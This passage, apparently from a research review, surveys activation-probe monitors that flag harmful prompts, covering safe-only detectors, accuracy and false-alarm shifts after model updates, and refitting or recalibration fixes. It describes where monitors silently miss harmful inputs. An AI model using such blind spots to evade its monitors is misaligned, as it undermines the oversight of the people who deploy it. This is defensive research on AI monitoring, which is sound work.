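| Ministral 8B | 0.914 / 67.5% | 0.896 / 68.5% | 0.993 / 96.4% |
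| Llama 3 8B | 0.937 / 45.7% | 0.912 / 45.0% | 0.972 / 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.915 / 42.9% | 0.917 / 58.1% | 0.993 / 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 0.900 / 53.5% | 0.919 / 71.9% | 0.990 / 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 0.856 / 26.4% | 0.904 / 64.2% | 0.983 / 94.2% |
| Qwen2 1.5B | 0.762 / 28.7% | 0.794 / 35.9% | 0.982 / 87.6% |

Chen and colleagues put the loss from training without harmful examples at 0.04 to 0.08 AUROC on the five larger models. But at a 5% false positive rate, the share of harmful cases caught by the best safe-only method on each of those models was 22 to 45 percentage points lower than the probe's. The probe had the advantage of training on the kinds of harm it was tested on. Removing a whole category of harm from its training data would better test whether safe-only detectors help with new attacks.

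The evidence for local sparsity is also mixed. On the five larger models, an ordinary Mahalanobis distance on the raw activations had a mean AUROC of 0.893, close to the 0.904 and 0.909 of the two new detectors. A version of the simple detector that chose the most frequent features separately for each cluster, which should use local structure more directly, reached only 0.790.

These results also used harmless test cases from the same sources as the training data. When Chen and colleagues added harmless cases from two new sources, a sentence-completion test and ordinary requests for help, the simple detector's AUROC fell to between 0.27 and 0.75 across the six models. On three of them it was below 0.5, so harmful cases usually scored lower than harmless ones. With the threshold set to flag 5% of familiar harmless cases, the detector flagged between 12% and 92% of the new ones.

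A small labelled sample repaired most of this. The researchers used 1% of the harmful cases and 1% of the new harmless ones, about 540 examples in the latter group, to rescale the score in each cluster:

new score = a_c · s + b_c,

where s is the old score and c is the cluster. A single a and b for all clusters would have left the ranking unchanged. Separate values help because harmful cases and new harmless cases gathered in different clusters. The simple detector's AUROC rose to at least 0.96 on every model, and it flagged at most 4.1% of the new harmless cases.

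After this repair, the detector is no longer fitted only to safe data. The labelled examples come from the same sources as the test cases, so the result shows how to adapt to a new source once someone has labelled part of it. The next unfamiliar source could cause the same false alarms.

### Does a one-degree change break a classifier?

An update to the monitored model changes its activations, so an activation probe can meet unfamiliar inputs even when users change nothing. Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) make the most dramatic claim about this in an ICLR workshop paper, *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*. They trained toxicity classifiers on a model's activation vector at the last token of each comment, scaled to length 1, and added random noise to the test vectors to imitate a model update. At a noise level of σ = 0.02, AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.50.

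The researchers equate this noise with a rotation of about one degree, but that doesn't match their formula for Gaussian noise, which adds noise with standard deviation σ to every coordinate separately. For an embedding with d = 896 coordinates, the noise vector has a length of about

σ√d = 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60.

Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the embedding, so it turns the embedding by about arctan(0.60), or 31 degrees. A one-degree turn takes noise of only about 0.0006 per coordinate. Sahoo and colleagues found that AUROC fell by less than 5% when σ was below 0.01, which corresponds to a turn of about 17 degrees, so their own results suggest a random one-degree turn would do little damage.

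The one-degree figure does fit another kind of drift in the study, which adds the same vector of length σ to every embedding. But adding the same vector shifts all of a linear classifier's scores by the same amount, apart from a small effect of rescaling, so AUROC should hardly change. The researchers nevertheless report that it fell to near chance for all three kinds of drift they tested, so the printed formula may not match the experiment.

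The finding about confidence is more useful, because it shows that an operator who watched only average confidence could miss the failure. As accuracy fell to 51.7%, the classifier's mean confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. However, independent noise destroys information in each embedding, whereas a model update changes all activations through the same new weights and may preserve the distinction the classifier needs. Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may behave differently from noise.

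### Probes after real updates

Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for harmfulness, high stakes, personal information and refusal on Gemma-2-2B and Qwen2.5-7B, then applied them unchanged to actual updated versions of the models. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered AUROC by 0.05 or more in only 1.9% of cases. Fine-tuning a small set of added weights did so in 43% of cases, and combining that with quantisation in 54%.

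The type of monitor mattered too. Across all updates, 57% of the tests of personal-information probes showed a drop this large, compared with 8% for refusal probes. Detection rates at strict thresholds fell more than AUROC. For the high-stakes probes, the median loss was 0.014 in AUROC but 12 percentage points in the detection rate at a 1% FPR.

Duan measured detection after choosing a new threshold for each FPR. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, instead kept the old threshold, as an operator might. They tested probes for harmful prompts on 16 public model updates, using thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts before the update. Two of the updates were paired with two datasets each, giving 18 comparisons. The FPR at least doubled in ten comparisons and fell by more than half in one.

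| Update | FPR after, relative to before | Detection before | Detection after | AUROC before | AUROC after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, base to instruct | 17.4 times | 39.6% | 79.1% | 0.917 | 0.911 |
| Gemma 2 9B, base to instruct | 6.8 times | 41.3% | 68.1% | 0.920 | 0.921 |
| Llama 3 8B to Llama 3.1 8B, base | 3.2 times | 42.0% | 57.0% | 0.916 | 0.916 |
| Phi-3 mini to Phi-3.5 mini | 1.2 times | 73.2% | 74.1% | 0.978 | 0.977 |
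| Mistral 7B Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.06 times | 73.8% | 36.5% | 0.978 | 0.973 |

In the first row, the average FPR rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. The result in the last row is more dangerous, because users would see fewer false alarms while the monitor missed nearly two-thirds of harmful prompts. AUROC changed by less than 0.006 in every comparison, and a rule based on Duan's criteria flagged none of them.

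Most of the change came from the mean and spread of the harmless scores. In the worked example with normally distributed scores, suppose an update multiplies every score by 1.3 and then adds 0.5. The ranking and the AUROC of 0.983 stay the same, but the FPR at the old threshold of 2.33 rises from 1% to 8%.

Large increases were more common when a base model became an instruction-following one than in updates between instruction-following versions. The two groups also differed in data and prompt format, so the kind of update may not be the reason. Fine-tuning on safety data can disrupt a monitor more than fine-tuning on general instructions. In a separate experiment with Mistral 7B, 25 steps of fine-tuning on safety data raised the FPR to as much as 21 times its target at the worst layer, compared with 1.6 times for general instructions.

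### What refitting requires

Refitting a probe means running labelled examples through the updated model, training on the new activations and setting a new threshold. Duan found that refitting recovered a median of 98.1% of the lost AUROC across 42 cases, so the new activations usually still contained the information the probe needed. If the monitor scores prompts, the developer can reuse the old prompts and labels. Refitting a monitor that scores the model's replies takes more work, because the updated model writes different replies and someone has to label them.

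Duan also tested a repair that needs no labels. It runs the same prompts through the old and new models and fits a matrix that converts new activations into approximations of the old ones. The old probe then scores the converted activations. The repair worked in all 111 cases that needed it. For personal information, it brought AUROC back to 0.853–0.861, compared with 0.855 before the update. The developer must still have the old model or its stored activations for those prompts.

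Restoring the ranking did not correct the false-alarm rate. Shire and Kim tried two ways of converting activations, and with one of them the false-alarm rate at the old threshold was still off by more than a factor of 1.5 in every setting tested. Recalculating the threshold worked much better. They ran 1,000 stored harmless prompts through the updated model and set the threshold at the score that 1% of them reached. In the nine comparisons where they tested this, the average false-alarm rate returned to between 0.98% and 1.02%.

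The new threshold also removes the apparent gain in detection. With the first Mistral update, detection rose from 39.6% to 79.1% at the old threshold, but was 35.1% after recalibration. As with Dolly and ToxicChat, the stored prompts must also resemble current traffic.

Bakker and Louizos (2026), in *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, designed probes that depend less on one model's activations. They describe each input by its angles to a fixed set of anchor examples:

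angle = arccos( u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖) ),

where u and v combine the activations of the input and the anchor from all layers. With 600 anchors, every model gives the probe 600 numbers, whatever its size. Moving the probe to a new model requires running the anchors through it but no new labels.

Bakker and Louizos report that these probes lose less performance than standard ones after updates. Moving a probe to a different model was harder. On BeaverTails, a set of prompts about harmful subjects, AUROC was 0.949 on the same model and 0.864 on a different one. A developer would still need to check the threshold after the move.

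Monitors that read a model's written reasoning don't depend on its activations, but they also need new validation when the model is updated. For example, OpenAI's September 2026 safety overview of GPT-6 Astra reports lower monitorability for that model's reasoning.
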